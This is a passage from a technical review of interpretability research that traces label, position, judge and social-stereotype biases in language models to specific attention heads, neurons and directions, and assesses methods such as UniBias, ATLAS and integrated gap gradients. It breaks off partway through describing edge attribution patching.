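| Score for "negative" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Activations on two positive reviews | 2.1, 1.9 | 4, 4 |
| Activations on two negative reviews | 2.0, 2.0 | 0, 0 |
| Relatedness | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Bias | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Variation | 0.04 | 1 |

Vectors P and Q look identical through the logit lens, and each pushes the model towards "positive" by 0.8 on average. P adds 0.8 on every review, whereas Q adds 1.6 on positive reviews and nothing on negative ones, so Q helps the model tell them apart. With a variation threshold of, say, 0.1, UniBias switches off P and keeps Q.

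The variation formula can also fail for neurons whose mean activation is negative, which Llama-2's gated design allows. These neurons get a negative ratio, which is below any positive threshold however much the activation varies. Unless the program handles this case, some vectors could be wrongly classed as constant.

UniBias sets the thresholds by trying many combinations on 20 labelled examples per class. For each combination, it masks (zeroes) the components that qualify and measures the average score of each label. It keeps the combination that makes these averages most even. It uses the examples' labels only to keep the classes balanced, and about 40 unlabelled examples per class worked about as well. Many combinations select the same components. On SST-2, 80 combinations for feedforward vectors produced only four different sets.

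The search therefore rewards balance, not accuracy, so an improvement in accuracy on new questions is a real result.

### Masking compared with correcting the output

Output calibration, the rival remedy, corrects the model's answers without changing the network. One version, contextual calibration, runs the prompt with a placeholder such as "N/A" in place of the review, so any preference for one answer can't come from the review. Suppose the model gives "positive" 70% and "negative" 30% on the placeholder, and 60% and 40% on a real review. Dividing the review's percentages by the placeholder's gives 0.86 for "positive" and 1.33 for "negative", so the corrected answer is "negative".

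Domain-context calibration replaces the placeholder with random words from the task's texts. Prototypical calibration clusters the model's output probabilities and matches each cluster to a label. Zhou and colleagues compared UniBias with all three on 12 datasets, using one example per class in the prompt. They ran each test with five different sets of examples. Average accuracy was as follows:

| Method | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B |
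|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 67.07% | 72.54% |
| Contextual calibration | 68.49% | 73.06% |
| Domain-context calibration | 68.70% | 72.08% |
| Prototypical calibration | 66.81% | 72.56% |
| UniBias | 70.46% | 75.51% |

UniBias scored about three points higher than the unmodified model at both model sizes, and beat the best calibration method by 1.76 and 2.45 points. It also made accuracy steadier. On SST-2 with the 7B model, the standard deviation across the five sets of examples fell from 6.03 to 0.62. With UniBias, accuracy changed by less than four points when the researchers varied the examples, their order and the prompt format.

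The gains are concentrated in a few datasets. In the 7B model, more than half of the total gain comes from three of the 12 datasets: SST-2, a five-grade version of SST-2, and TREC, in which questions are classified by the type of answer they call for. In the 13B model, 44% comes from COPA, a cause-and-effect dataset with only 100 test questions. The unmodified model's accuracy on COPA varied widely between sets of examples.

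On the four-option tests, where the preference for A should matter most, UniBias raised the 13B model's score by 0.27 points on ARC and 0.02 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. All three calibration methods lowered its scores on both.

It is less clear what we can learn about the inside of the model from masking's advantage over calibration. Masking vector P lowers the gap between "positive" and "negative" by about 0.8 on every review. Subtracting 0.8 from the final score has the same direct effect and doesn't require looking inside the model. The more strictly a component meets the low-variation criterion, the more closely masking it resembles calibration.

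The extra two points must therefore come from something else. The masked components may also influence later layers in ways that a correction to the output can't undo, which would be a good reason to intervene inside the model. Or UniBias may just find a better correction, because it fits its thresholds to balanced examples from the task, while contextual calibration relies on a placeholder. A calibration method that chose its constants to balance the label scores on the same 20 examples per class would help separate the two explanations, but Zhou and colleagues did not include one.

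### Vectors, heads and a shared set

Masking only the attention heads raised the 7B model's average accuracy from 67.07% to 69.69%, while masking only the feedforward vectors raised it to 68.39%. On TREC, masking the heads produced nearly all of the gain. On ARC, masking the vectors changed accuracy only from 51.90% to 51.92%, even though Zhou and colleagues had found that feedforward vectors favour the letter "A" on that dataset, under slightly different conditions (no examples in the prompt). A preference that is easy to see through the logit lens may have hardly any effect on accuracy.

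On SST-2, masking either the feedforward vectors or the attention heads improved accuracy nearly as much as masking both. Accuracy rose from 87.22% to 94.17% with the vectors masked, to 94.22% with the heads masked, and to 94.54% with both. This makes it harder to tell where the bias is located, because the search aims for balance and may mask enough feedforward vectors to offset a preference that arises in the heads, or the reverse, which would correct the answers without changing the source of the bias.

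UniBias normally runs a new search for components for each task and prompt. Zhou and colleagues also tested a fixed set of eight heads that the search had often picked out, masking the same eight on six tasks. All eight were in layers 16 to 25 of Llama-2 7B, which has 1,024 heads, and they included head 29 in layer 16. Average accuracy rose from 70.84% to 73.98%, compared with 74.84% for task-specific sets. Masking less than 1% of the heads therefore gave more than three quarters of the improvement from task-specific sets, without a new search.

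This is the study's strongest evidence for localisation, because a component that favours one answer whatever the question should do so on more than one task. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had chosen the heads on some tasks and tested them on others, but they don't report doing so.

### Would other components have done as well?

Zhou and colleagues don't report a test that masks randomly chosen components. This matters less than it would for a stereotype score, because damaging a model rarely makes it more accurate on 12 datasets. Still, masking almost any components shifts the balance between labels a little, and UniBias tries several sets and keeps the one with the best balance. A fair control would do the same with random sets before measuring accuracy.

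They also don't test what else the masked model can do. Each of the 12 tasks requires one label from a short, known list. Head 29 in layer 16 favours the end of the prompt, which is a fault when the prompt is a list of examples. The same behaviour could be useful in a conversation, where the latest message usually matters most. The possible loss of useful behaviour is the main risk in permanently editing a general assistant, but it matters little for a model that only sorts reviews, because the mask can be removed for other work.

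The method also can't be applied directly to open-ended writing, because all three criteria use the scores of known label words. *Benford's Curse* (2025) comes slightly closer to open-ended writing by looking for neurons behind models' preference for certain digits when they write numbers. It multiplies each feedforward vector by its activation, measures how strongly the result favours the digit 1, and then switches off the top 0.01% of neurons, which would be about 35 in a model the size of Llama-2 7B.

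Even this edit applies only while the model is writing a digit, and the next token must be a digit, which in effect turns part of an open answer back into a choice among ten labels. These restrictions are meant to avoid disrupting anything else the neurons do.

### Is a preference for a position a matter of a few heads?

Other studies have found position-sensitive heads in other models. *Anchored Answers* (2024) traces the preference for option A in four sizes of GPT-2 and finds two dominant heads in each, all towards the end of the network. In one example from the smallest model, where the correct answer was B, both heads gave more attention to "A" just before the model answered.

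The study also edits the feedforward vectors that promote "A". After the edit, the logit lens shows "C" and "B" as the top words for one of these vectors in the medium-sized model. The vector no longer promotes "A", but this result alone doesn't show that it has become neutral.

Investment advice is a harder test because the right answer is less clear and the criteria vary. In *Tracing Positional Bias in Financial Decision-Making*, Dimino, Saxena and colleagues (2025) asked three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 which of two companies was the better investment. They used 18 large US technology and media companies, presented every pair in both orders, and specified a criterion for each choice, such as growth, risk or dividends. They measured how much a company's probability of being chosen rose when the prompt named it first.

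In the smallest model (1.5B parameters), the typical gain was between 62 and 83 percentage points, depending on the criterion for the choice. In the 14B model, it was close to zero for most criteria but still 28 points for risk. When the researchers told this model it was a "conservative" investment advisor, the bias on risk vanished, but the bias on growth went from almost zero to −48.8 points, a strong preference for the company named second.

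These results don't fit a component that favours the same answer whatever the question. Such a component's effect can seem to disappear when the rest of the model strongly favours one answer, but it can't reverse direction. Something in the model must combine the position of the options with the question or the instructions.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that position bias in economic choices is concentrated where the two options are close in value. Adding the same amount to the first option's score in every question could still produce this pattern. For example, adding 0.8 raises the probability of choosing the first option from 50% to 69% when the choice is even, but only from 95% to 98% when the model already strongly prefers it.

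Dimino and colleagues also looked for the heads responsible. They switched off one head at a time, measured the change in the score gap between the two companies, and kept the heads whose effects were above the 90th percentile. They did this for two wordings of the question, "Between X and Y, which is the better investment based on growth?" and "Based on growth, which is the better investment: X or Y?". Depending on the model, between 39.5% and 45.7% of the heads they kept were the same for both wordings.

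Two random selections of a tenth of the heads would share about 10% of their heads, so the overlap is well above chance. But more than half of the selected heads differed between two wordings of the same question, which seems to contradict Dimino and colleagues' conclusion that wording changes when the bias enters but not which heads carry it.

A head that helps the model compare Microsoft with Tesla on their merits would also change the score gap. Averaging over both orders can cancel that effect, but a single prompt can't show whether a head responds to the company or to its position. Zhang and colleagues identify a "universal" set of five heads in each of the smaller models and 13 in the largest, all but one of them in the middle or later layers. They call these layers "bias engines", which is a stronger term than the experiment supports. They don't test whether switching off the heads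 makes the advice less biased.

A different explanation for position bias is the design that nearly all language models share. In *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute the bias to causal attention, which lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens, and to position embeddings, which tell the model where each token stands. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* argues mathematically that causal attention by itself tilts attention towards early positions. At each layer, tokens draw on the states of earlier tokens, which already carry information from the tokens before them, so the start of the text gains influence with depth.

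If this is right, every head starts with some position bias, and masking eight of them doesn't remove the source of that bias. But the design can't be the whole explanation, since head 29 in layer 16 favours the last example and head 19 in the same layer doesn't. Training must have given the two heads different roles. I think the design makes some position bias likely, and training determines which heads add to it and in what direction.

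Position information can also sit in the residual stream, the model's running state. *Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) studies long prompts, in which models pay more attention to relevant information at the start or end than in the middle. It finds that this unevenness comes partly from individual channels, single numbers in the residual stream that rise or fall steadily with a token's position. According to Zhang and colleagues, rescaling one of these channels made models more robust on tests with long prompts. Many heads read from the residual stream, so rescaling a channel affects all of them without anyone having to identify them.

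*Discovering Bias in Latent Space* presents SteerFair, which also works on the model's running state. It uses unlabelled data to build examples of a simple bad rule, such as "the first option is correct", and then finds the directions in the activations that correspond to that rule. On three benchmarks, steering away from these directions made performance vary less between versions of a prompt. SteerFair beat a supervised method trained on 100 labelled examples by an average of 10.86 points of accuracy, and matched one trained on 500. So a bias towards the first option can be easy to reduce without knowing which heads produce it.

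### Models that grade other models

Developers often use language models as judges to grade other models' answers, and may train new models on those grades, which can pass on a judge's bias. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges on 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks. They added cues that should not affect the grade, such as a note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful, or a label attributing it to the old model GPT-2. Other cues changed the answer's length, tone or citations, or named its author's social group, which comes close to a test of social bias.

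Negative cues lowered the average grade, on a scale of 1 to 10, by 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) to 0.94 points (Qwen3-14B). Positive cues had little effect overall. In Llama-3.1-8B, the note about unhappy reviewers lowered the grade most, by 1.56 points. A note that 92% of reviewers had found the answer helpful also lowered the grade, so the judge wasn't simply agreeing with the majority.

UniBias would probably miss biases triggered by irrelevant content in a prompt. A component that is active only when the prompt includes a note about unhappy reviewers varies too much to meet the low-variation criterion. That criterion is meant to protect components that respond to a prompt's content, but it doesn't distinguish relevant content from irrelevant content.

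Xu and colleagues gave three open models pairs of grading prompts that differed only in whether they contained a biasing cue. They recorded each model's running state at the last token, then used the pairs in which the cue had clearly changed the grade to find the directions in which the states differed. In layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B, each type of bias occupied about three to five directions. Adding the main direction to the state on a prompt without the cue made the model grade as if the cue were present, and subtracting it on a prompt with the cue returned the grade to nearly its normal level.

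They also ran a kind of control that the UniBias study lacks. Random directions of the same length moved the grades by at least ten times less. Directions taken from another type of bias moved them 2 to 2.5 times less than the matching direction, but 2.8 to 4.5 times more than random ones. The biases therefore partly overlap, and an edit aimed at one will probably affect others. They kept the steering weak enough that at least 93% of the outputs were still valid, so a malfunctioning judge doesn't explain the effect.

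This is good evidence that a direction in the residual stream controls the biased grading. It doesn't show which heads or feedforward vectors are responsible, because every component in the earlier layers can contribute to the state at that point. Xu and colleagues claim that the direction is sufficient to control the grade, not that the cue acts only through it.

The directions are useful even without an edit. A simple linear formula used the state's position along them at each layer to predict whether a judge would mark an answer down by at least a point. On three benchmarks not used to train the formula, it scored 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A language model that saw only the text scored 0.63. Someone who relies on an automatic judge could use such a formula to flag doubtful grades for a second look.

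## Which layers, heads and neurons carry social stereotypes?

A social bias, unlike an answer bias, depends on whom the prompt mentions, so researchers look for its source by changing that person and seeing which components respond. Vig and colleagues established this approach in their 2020 study of gender bias in GPT-2. Later studies have found biased components nearly everywhere, from the first layer to the last.

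### Changing "nurse" to "man"

Vig and colleagues borrowed causal mediation analysis from statistics. If a drug gives patients headaches and they take aspirin, which also affects the disease, the analysis separates the drug's direct effect on the disease from its effect through the aspirin. In a language model, changing the word "nurse" corresponds to giving the drug, and a head or another component corresponds to the aspirin.

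Their measure of bias, y, is the probability of the anti-stereotypical pronoun divided by that of the stereotypical one. The "set-gender" intervention changes "nurse" to "man", and its total effect is the proportional change in y:

total effect = y(man) / y(nurse) − 1 = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

For a component z, the direct and indirect effects are

direct effect = y("man" in the prompt, z as it was for "nurse") / y(nurse) − 1

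indirect effect = y("nurse" in the prompt, z as it was for "man") / y(nurse) − 1

If giving one head its "man" value doubles y on the nurse prompt, that head has an indirect effect of 1.

Vig and colleagues ran one version of this test on 17 sentence templates and 169 occupations. Their "neurons" are the individual numbers in the residual stream at the occupation word, not feedforward neurons. In the smallest GPT-2, swapping about 4% of these numbers (roughly 400), strongest first, was enough to match the total effect. Of these, 57% came from the token vectors or the output of the first layer.

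This early concentration is less informative than it looks. Before the first layer, the state at "nurse" contains only the word and its position, so replacing that state with the one for "man" is the same as changing the word in the prompt. A large effect there only confirms where the word enters the model.

Vig and colleagues measured an effect of 112.3 when they swapped all the activations at once, but the effects of swapping them one at a time added up to only 4.0. They conclude that the activations reinforce each other, but part of the difference follows from how they measure the effect. Adding to a word's score multiplies the ratio, so two components that each double the ratio have separate effects of 1 and a joint effect of 3, even if they don't interact.

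To study attention heads, the team used WinoBias sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". They compared the continuation "was caring", which implies that the pronoun refers to the nurse, with "was screaming", which implies that it refers to the farmer. They then replaced only the attention weights at the pronoun with those from the same sentence with "he". In the smallest GPT-2, swapping ten of the 144 heads had the same effect as swapping all of them, and the first six heads the search picked were in layers 4 and 5 of 12. A model with random weights showed no such pattern, so it must come from training.

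The ten heads reproduce the effect, but they may not be its only source, because many of the other heads reduce the bias. If some heads add 15 to an effect and others subtract 5, the total is 10, which two thirds of the positive contribution would be enough to match. The main results also leave out sentences on which the model showed little or no bias. For the smallest GPT-2, this left 87 of 160 sentences and raised the average total effect from 0.12 to 0.25.

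One of the strongest heads, head 10 in layer 5, attends directly to the person who fits the stereotype. An earlier study linked the same head to working out whom a pronoun refers to, which the model also has to do in sentences without stereotypes.

### Three heads in BERT

Testing every head separately takes many runs of the model. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Bias A-head?*, estimate all the effects at once. They multiply each head's output by a number m, which is normally 1, and calculate how quickly a bias measure would change if m changed slightly:

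bias score of a head = slope of |SEAT| with respect to m, at m = 1

SEAT, the Sentence Encoder Association Test, compares the model's final vectors for different words. Its score is far from zero if, for example, the vector for "emotional" is closer to those for women's words and the vector for "doctor" is closer to those for men's words. A head with a positive bias score increases the association, so removing it should reduce the bias. However, the slope describes only the effect of a small change in m, and removing a head is a large change.

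Yang and colleagues therefore also masked heads in BERT-base and measured the effect. They checked for damage with pseudo-perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts ordinary text.

| Heads masked | SEAT | Pseudo-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 4.09 |
| 3 with the highest bias scores | 1.21 | 4.16 |
| 3 with the lowest bias scores | 1.39 | 4.20 |
| 3 random heads | 1.36 | 4.13 |
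| All 45 with positive bias scores | 1.21 | 5.75 |
| 45 random heads | 1.46 | 5.80 |

The comparison with random heads is good evidence that the top three heads matter, but they account for only about a tenth of the SEAT score. Masking 42 more heads did not reduce the score further and made the model worse at predicting text.

A second measure, based on the probabilities of "he" and "she", gave mixed results. Masking the ten highest-scoring heads reduced the association of women with arts and men with mathematics from 1.23 to 0.86, but left the association of women with family and men with careers at 1.39. Masking all 45 heads raised the family and career association to 1.57. So heads that contribute to one gender stereotype may have no effect on another, or may counteract it.

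Yang and colleagues also replaced "women" with "men" in sentences like "women are emotional" and compared the attention between the group word and the stereotype word. In one biased head, this attention fell from 0.0167 to 0.0073. On average, heads with positive bias scores gave significantly more attention to the stereotyped pairing, while the other heads showed no significant difference. The biased heads were spread across all layers in both BERT and GPT-2. For racial bias in BERT, some of the highest scores were in the upper layers.

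### ATLAS and the last third of the layers

Adiga, Nushi and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Attention Speaks Volumes*, look for bias in whole layers instead of single heads. Their prompts make a model choose between two people without enough information to decide. In one, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a cab on Uber, and the question is who was not comfortable using the phone. Their method, ATLAS, has three steps.

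1. Run the prompt and note which person the model prefers.
2. In each layer, measure how much attention the last token pays to that person, averaged over the heads. Keep the three layers with the most.
3. In those layers, multiply this attention by a factor between 0.01 and 1, chosen to bring the two people's probabilities as close together as possible.

In the four models tested, the attention peaked in roughly the last third of the layers. In GPT-J, the peak was around layer 20 of 28.

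Adiga and colleagues score a model by averaging e^(1 − b) over the prompts, where b is the probability the model assigns to the preferred person divided by the probability it assigns to the other. A score of 1 means no preference. ATLAS raised GPT-J's score on BBQ's questions about age from 0.309 to 0.746. If b were the same on every prompt, it would have fallen from about 2.2 to 1.3. Over 13 sets of prompts, the average gain in score was 0.31 for GPT-J and 0.13 for Llama 3.

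They also applied the same scaling to random layers and to layers that ranked in the middle or at the bottom. None of these reduced the bias as much, so the choice of layer matters. The size of the improvement is harder to interpret, because ATLAS tunes its scaling factors on each prompt using the same ratio that determines the score.

A more basic problem is that the ranking doesn't depend on a stereotype. If a model were asked whether an elephant or a mouse is heavier, ATLAS would find the layers that attend most to "elephant" and weaken the model's preference for the correct answer. Adiga and colleagues also tried ranking layers by the difference in attention between the two people, which seems closer to a measure of bias, but this reduced the bias less. Their results are good evidence that a choice between two people depends on attention in the later layers, but weaker evidence that the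 stereotype originates there.

The edit also often reverses the choice. GPT-J picked the other person on between 26% of prompts (religion) and 83% (race combined with socioeconomic status). This can happen when the two probabilities are nearly equal, since the model still has to name someone. Perplexity rose by only 0.82% on average, so the text remained fluent, though the answer it gives can still be arbitrary.

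### Integrated gap gradients

The method for finding knowledge neurons scores each feedforward neuron by how much it raises the probability of one word. In *The Devil Is in the Neurons*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) adapted it to social bias with integrated gap gradients, which scores each neuron by how much it contributes to the gap in probability between two words.

Suppose BERT has to fill in the last word of "The gender of this lonely person is …". It gives "female" a probability of 0.50 and "male" 0.30, a gap of 0.20. We then set two neurons to zero, one at a time (all the numbers here are invented):

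| | "female" | "male" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Neuron A at zero | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Neuron B at zero | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.04 |

Neuron A raises the probability of both words by 0.20. Its job may be to signal that a word for a gender comes next. Neuron B favours "female" at the expense of "male". The original method would give A the higher score for "female", 0.20 compared with 0.08. Integrated gap gradients gives A a score of 0 and B a score of 0.16, because only B widens the gap. The formula is the one for knowledge neurons, with the size of the gap, G, in place of the probability of one word:

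score of neuron i = mᵢ × ∫₀¹ G′(γmᵢ) dγ

Liu and colleagues approximate the integral in 20 steps. With four steps and a normal activation of 2, we would set neuron B to 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 and measure the slope of the gap each time. If the slopes were 0.06, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.06, their average would be 0.08. Multiplying that by the normal activation of 2 gives 0.16, the same as the difference between the normal gap and the gap at zero.

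One study used 193,800 prompts, built from 17 templates, that combined pairs such as female and male or poor and rich with positive and negative adjectives. A neuron counted as biased if its score was at least 20% of the highest. In BERT, an average of about 15 neurons per comparison qualified for ethnicity, and fewer than four for each of the other kinds of bias. As with knowledge neurons, the count depends on the threshold.

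Liu and colleagues tested their choice of neurons on FairBERTa, a version of the masked model RoBERTa trained on text altered to reduce stereotypes. For gender combined with negative adjectives, setting the chosen neurons to zero shrank the gap by 23%, and doubling their activations widened it by 29%. Changing the same number of random neurons had little effect. The doubling result makes the evidence stronger than zeroing alone, because damage to the model would not explain why doubling widens the gap.

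They then tested the edited models on StereoSet, which they had not used to find the neurons. For RoBERTa, the results were as follows:

| | Stereotype score (ideal 50) | Language score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 62.46 | 91.70 | 68.85 |
| Neurons from the gap method at zero | 57.43 | 91.39 | 77.81 |
| Neurons from the original method at zero | 53.82 | 30.61 | 28.27 |

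The edit in the last row came closest to the ideal of 50, but the model then ranked a meaningful continuation above an unrelated one only 31% of the time, less often than random choice would. Zeroing neurons like A removes information the model uses to predict which kind of word fits. The gap method removed about 40% of RoBERTa's excess over 50 and left its language score almost unchanged.

Most of the biased neurons were in the last three of the 12 layers. The last layer contained 55.7% of them in BERT and 36.4% in RoBERTa. FairBERTa had nearly as many biased neurons as RoBERTa on average (10.06 compared with 10.35), but 26.0% of them were in the first two layers, compared with 2.9% in RoBERTa. Liu and colleagues speculate that FairBERTa is less biased because neurons further from the output do less harm. They did not test this by moving the neurons' contributions from one layer to another.

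### Neurons for a stereotype or for a word?

In January 2026, Voria, Openja and colleagues returned to the original method in *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers*. They wrote 1,018 stereotypes from CrowS-Pairs as triplets, such as "young people, lack, work ethic". They used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to turn each triplet into ten sentences with the group left blank, such as "… are often accused of lacking work ethic". They then searched four versions of BERT for neurons that raised the probability of the missing group.

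Voria and colleagues found an average of 1.3 to 2.5 neurons per stereotype. They grouped these by kind of bias, with about 13 to 18 neurons in each group, and set them to zero. They then measured perplexity on the missing word. Perplexity rises when the model gives that word a lower probability. They used prompts about other kinds of bias as a control.

| Model | Perplexity on target prompts, relative to before | Perplexity on control prompts, relative to before |
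|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, cased | 1.93 | 1.30 |
| BERT-base, uncased | 2.34 | 2.03 |
| BERT-large, cased | 1.71 | 1.31 |
| BERT-large, uncased | 1.75 | 1.42 |

Perplexity rose more on the target prompts than on the control prompts in every model, so the neurons are at least partly specific. But in the uncased BERT-base, perplexity also doubled on the control prompts, which doesn't fit the paper's conclusion that the edit leaves general fluency largely intact.

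The experiment also doesn't separate stereotypes from vocabulary. A neuron that promotes "young people" in any sentence would raise the probability of the stereotyped answer. Zeroing that neuron would raise the perplexity, but it would have much less effect on prompts about religion or disability, where the missing words are different. To find a stereotype, we would need to know whether "young people" became less likely compared with "old people". Voria and colleagues measured only one side of that comparison, a problem that the gap method solves.

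They also suppressed the biased neurons in BERT models fine-tuned for particular software engineering tasks. Accuracy at detecting rude comments, a disrespectful tone and sentiment did not change at all. This is reassuring for those narrow tasks, but we can infer little from it about what other abilities the models may have lost.

### Suppressing 500 neurons in Llama, Gemma and Olmo

BERT is a small model from 2018. Gamboa, Feng and Lee applied integrated gap gradients to three newer instruction-following models in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (November 2026). The study covered English, Chinese, German and Filipino, and seven kinds of bias: gender, sexual orientation, religion, age, nationality, disability and socioeconomic status. The Filipino data covered only gender and sexual orientation.

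Liu and colleagues look for neurons that widen the gap in either direction. Gamboa and colleagues' only change to the method was to subtract the probability of the less stereotyped word from that of the more stereotyped one, so a neuron scores highly only if it pushes the model towards the stereotype. They found the neurons with translated versions of CrowS-Pairs, set the top 500 (about 0.1% of the total in Llama-3.1-8B) to zero and tested the models on BBQ.

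| Model | BBQ bias score before | BBQ bias score after | Change in general accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.07 | −10.29 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.60 | 0.47 | −4.41 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.39 | 0.29 | −1.51 |

Gamboa and colleagues also tried choosing neurons by activation alone, looking for ones that fire on stereotyped sentences about one kind of bias but rarely on other text, including sentences from Wikipedia. In Llama, they found an average of 747 such neurons per kind of bias, but suppressing them lowered the bias score only to 0.38. In German, the score rose from 0.21 to 0.30. So a neuron can respond strongly to stereotyped text without contributing much to stereotyped answers.

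They don't report suppressing random neurons. The activation method is a partial control, since it shows that removing many neurons is not enough to bring Llama's score close to zero, but random neurons from the same layers as the chosen 500 might have had a larger effect.

The search found mostly different neurons for a bias in different languages, such as English and Filipino. Any two languages shared between 6.6% and 30.6% of their top 500 neurons, with the highest figure for English and Chinese in Llama. Two sets of 500 neurons drawn at random from even just Llama's last two layers would share less than 2%, so chance doesn't explain the overlap. The overlap between kinds of bias was larger and more variable, from 11.4% to 80.8%.

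### Less stereotyping or less coherent answers?

The drop from 0.47 to 0.07 in Llama looks like a near-complete repair. Whether it is one depends on how the model reached the lower score. Gamboa and colleagues use the BBQ questions that don't give enough information, so the correct answer is always "unknown". The score is

bias score = (1 − share of "unknown" answers) × (2 × share of the other answers that fit the stereotype − 1)

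If every answer is one of the three options, this is the share of stereotyped answers minus the share of anti-stereotyped ones. Very different patterns can produce the same result, as these invented examples show:

| | Stereotyped | Anti-stereotyped | "Unknown" | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 60% | 13% | 27% | 0.47 |
| After an edit that makes the model more careful | 20% | 13% | 67% | 0.07 |
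| After an edit that makes it answer almost at random | 37% | 30% | 33% | 0.07 |

A model scores 0 if it guesses at random among the three options, or if it always picks option A and the order of the options varies. The score alone therefore can't distinguish a fairer model from a broken one, and Gamboa and colleagues don't report how often the models answered "unknown" or gave an invalid answer.

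The drop in general accuracy gives a rough estimate of how much of the fall in bias the damage could explain. Llama's accuracy on knowledge questions in the four languages fell from 53.5% to 43.2%. Guessing would give 25% on these four-option tests, so Llama's margin over guessing shrank by about 36%. If the edit had turned 36% of the BBQ answers into guesses and left the rest unchanged, Llama's bias score would have fallen from 0.47 to about 0.30. The same calculation gives 0.52 for Gemma and 0.35 for Olmo, compared with measured scores of 0.47 and 0.29.

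On these assumptions, general damage accounts for about 40% to 65% of the drop, depending on the model. The rest could be a real reduction in stereotyping or further damage. The researchers chose the neurons using prompts about social groups, so suppressing them may impair answers about social groups more than answers about history or science. Olmo provides the strongest evidence of the three for reduced stereotyping because its accuracy hardly changed, but its bias score fell by only a quarter.

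The choice of stereotypes may also exaggerate the improvement. The score covers only the 150 stereotypes on which each model was most biased before the edit. Because these started at the extreme, an edit that merely shuffled the model's preferences would lower their average. The score would also exclude any stereotype that started weak and became stronger.

The other half of BBQ, where the text does identify the right person, could distinguish between the two explanations. A model that has become more careful should still answer those questions correctly, while one that has lost its coherence would get both halves wrong.

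### Where each study finds the bias

*Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) picked the 200 attention features and 200 feedforward features in GPT-2 with the highest "contrastive ratio", which it treats as a sign of possible bias. According to Gamboa and colleagues, a 2023 study by Chintam and colleagues found GPT-2's gender-biased heads mostly in the last four layers.

| Study | Model | Bias | Method | Layers |
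|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Gender | Swapping attention weights at the pronoun | Middle, especially 4 and 5 of 12 |
| Vig and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Gender | Swapping parts of the state at the occupation word | Mostly the token vectors and first layer |
| Chintam and colleagues | GPT-2 | Gender | Masking heads | Last four |
| Yang and colleagues | BERT-base, GPT-2 small | Gender; also race in BERT | Slope of the SEAT score for each head | All |
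| *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* | GPT-2 | Stereotypes | Contrastive ratio | Attention peaks at 0 and 5, feedforward at 4 (numbered 0 to 11) |
| Adiga and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Llama 2, Llama 3 | Age, gender, race and others | Attention from the last token to the preferred person | About the last third |
| Liu and colleagues | BERT, RoBERTa | Nine kinds | Integrated gap gradients | Mostly the last three of 12 |
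| Voria and colleagues | Four versions of BERT | Nine kinds | Knowledge-neuron search | Similar to knowledge neurons, which are mostly in the top layers |
| Gamboa and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B; similar in Gemma and Olmo | Seven kinds | Integrated gap gradients | Mostly 31 and 32 of 32; disability also in early layers |

Edge attribution, which scores the connections between components, has pointed to both early and late layers. The analysis behind DAMA, a weight edit for gender bias, points to feedforward layers in the upper middle of the model.

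Differences between models explain only part of the disagreement, and the choice of method seems to matter more. For GPT-2 small alone, the rows list the first layer, the middle layers, the last four layers and all layers, while integrated gap gradients points to the last layers in models as different as BERT and Llama. The peaks in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* are also modest. The last four layers, a third of the model, contain 30% of the attention features and about 30% of the feedforward features, which is close to an even spread.

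One reason is that the methods measure different stages of the same process. Swapping the state at "nurse" detects the start of the process that leads from that word to "she". Liu and colleagues examine neurons at the blank, and Adiga and colleagues measure attention from the last token, so both approaches are better suited to detecting the end. A gap score also tends to rank late neurons higher, because fewer layers remain to cancel their effect. These results could therefore all be correct, with early, middle and late layers contributing to the same bias.

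The choice of metric can change which components appear to carry stereotypes, even when the model and the sentences stay the same. When Vig and colleagues extended their study to BERT-large, the effect was concentrated in a few heads under one way of scoring the continuations and spread out under another. SEAT measures associations between final vectors, while the gap method measures the probabilities of particular words, so they need not identify the same components.

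Differences in method and metric don't fully explain why biased neurons turn up in different layers. Liu and colleagues used the same method on RoBERTa and FairBERTa, which share a design, and found many more biased neurons in the early layers of FairBERTa, so the difference must come from training. Using one method on Llama, Gamboa and colleagues found that the neurons for disability were much more concentrated in layers 1–2, 7–8 and 11 than those for any other kind of bias. Either Llama processes disability differently, or the disability prompts differ from the others in some other way, such as their wording. The second explanation is hard to rule out because there were only about 60 disability prompts in each of the three languages that had them.

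## Are the same components responsible each time, and do they do other work?

Editing a fixed set of components can remove a bias only if the same components produce it on every prompt, and the edit is safe only if those components do little else. Two studies tested both conditions on edges, the connections between components, which allow more selective edits than whole heads or layers.

### Scoring every edge at once

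The smallest GPT-2 has 158 components, counting each head, each feedforward layer, the input and the output. Each component takes in the sum of all earlier components' outputs, so 32,491 edges connect them. GPT-2 Large has 810,703 edges. Ordinary activation patching needs a separate run of the model for each edge, which takes far too long on the larger models.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduced a faster method called edge attribution patching. It estimates the effect of patching each edge using two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that computes gradients during training.

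1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "Afghan people are so", and record what each edge carries.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt with the same number of tokens, such as "Emirati people are so", and record the same values.
3. Choose a bias score L, for example the probability of a positive next word. Use the backward pass to find how quickly L changes as each edge's value on the clean prompt changes.
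4. Estimate the effect of patching each edge:

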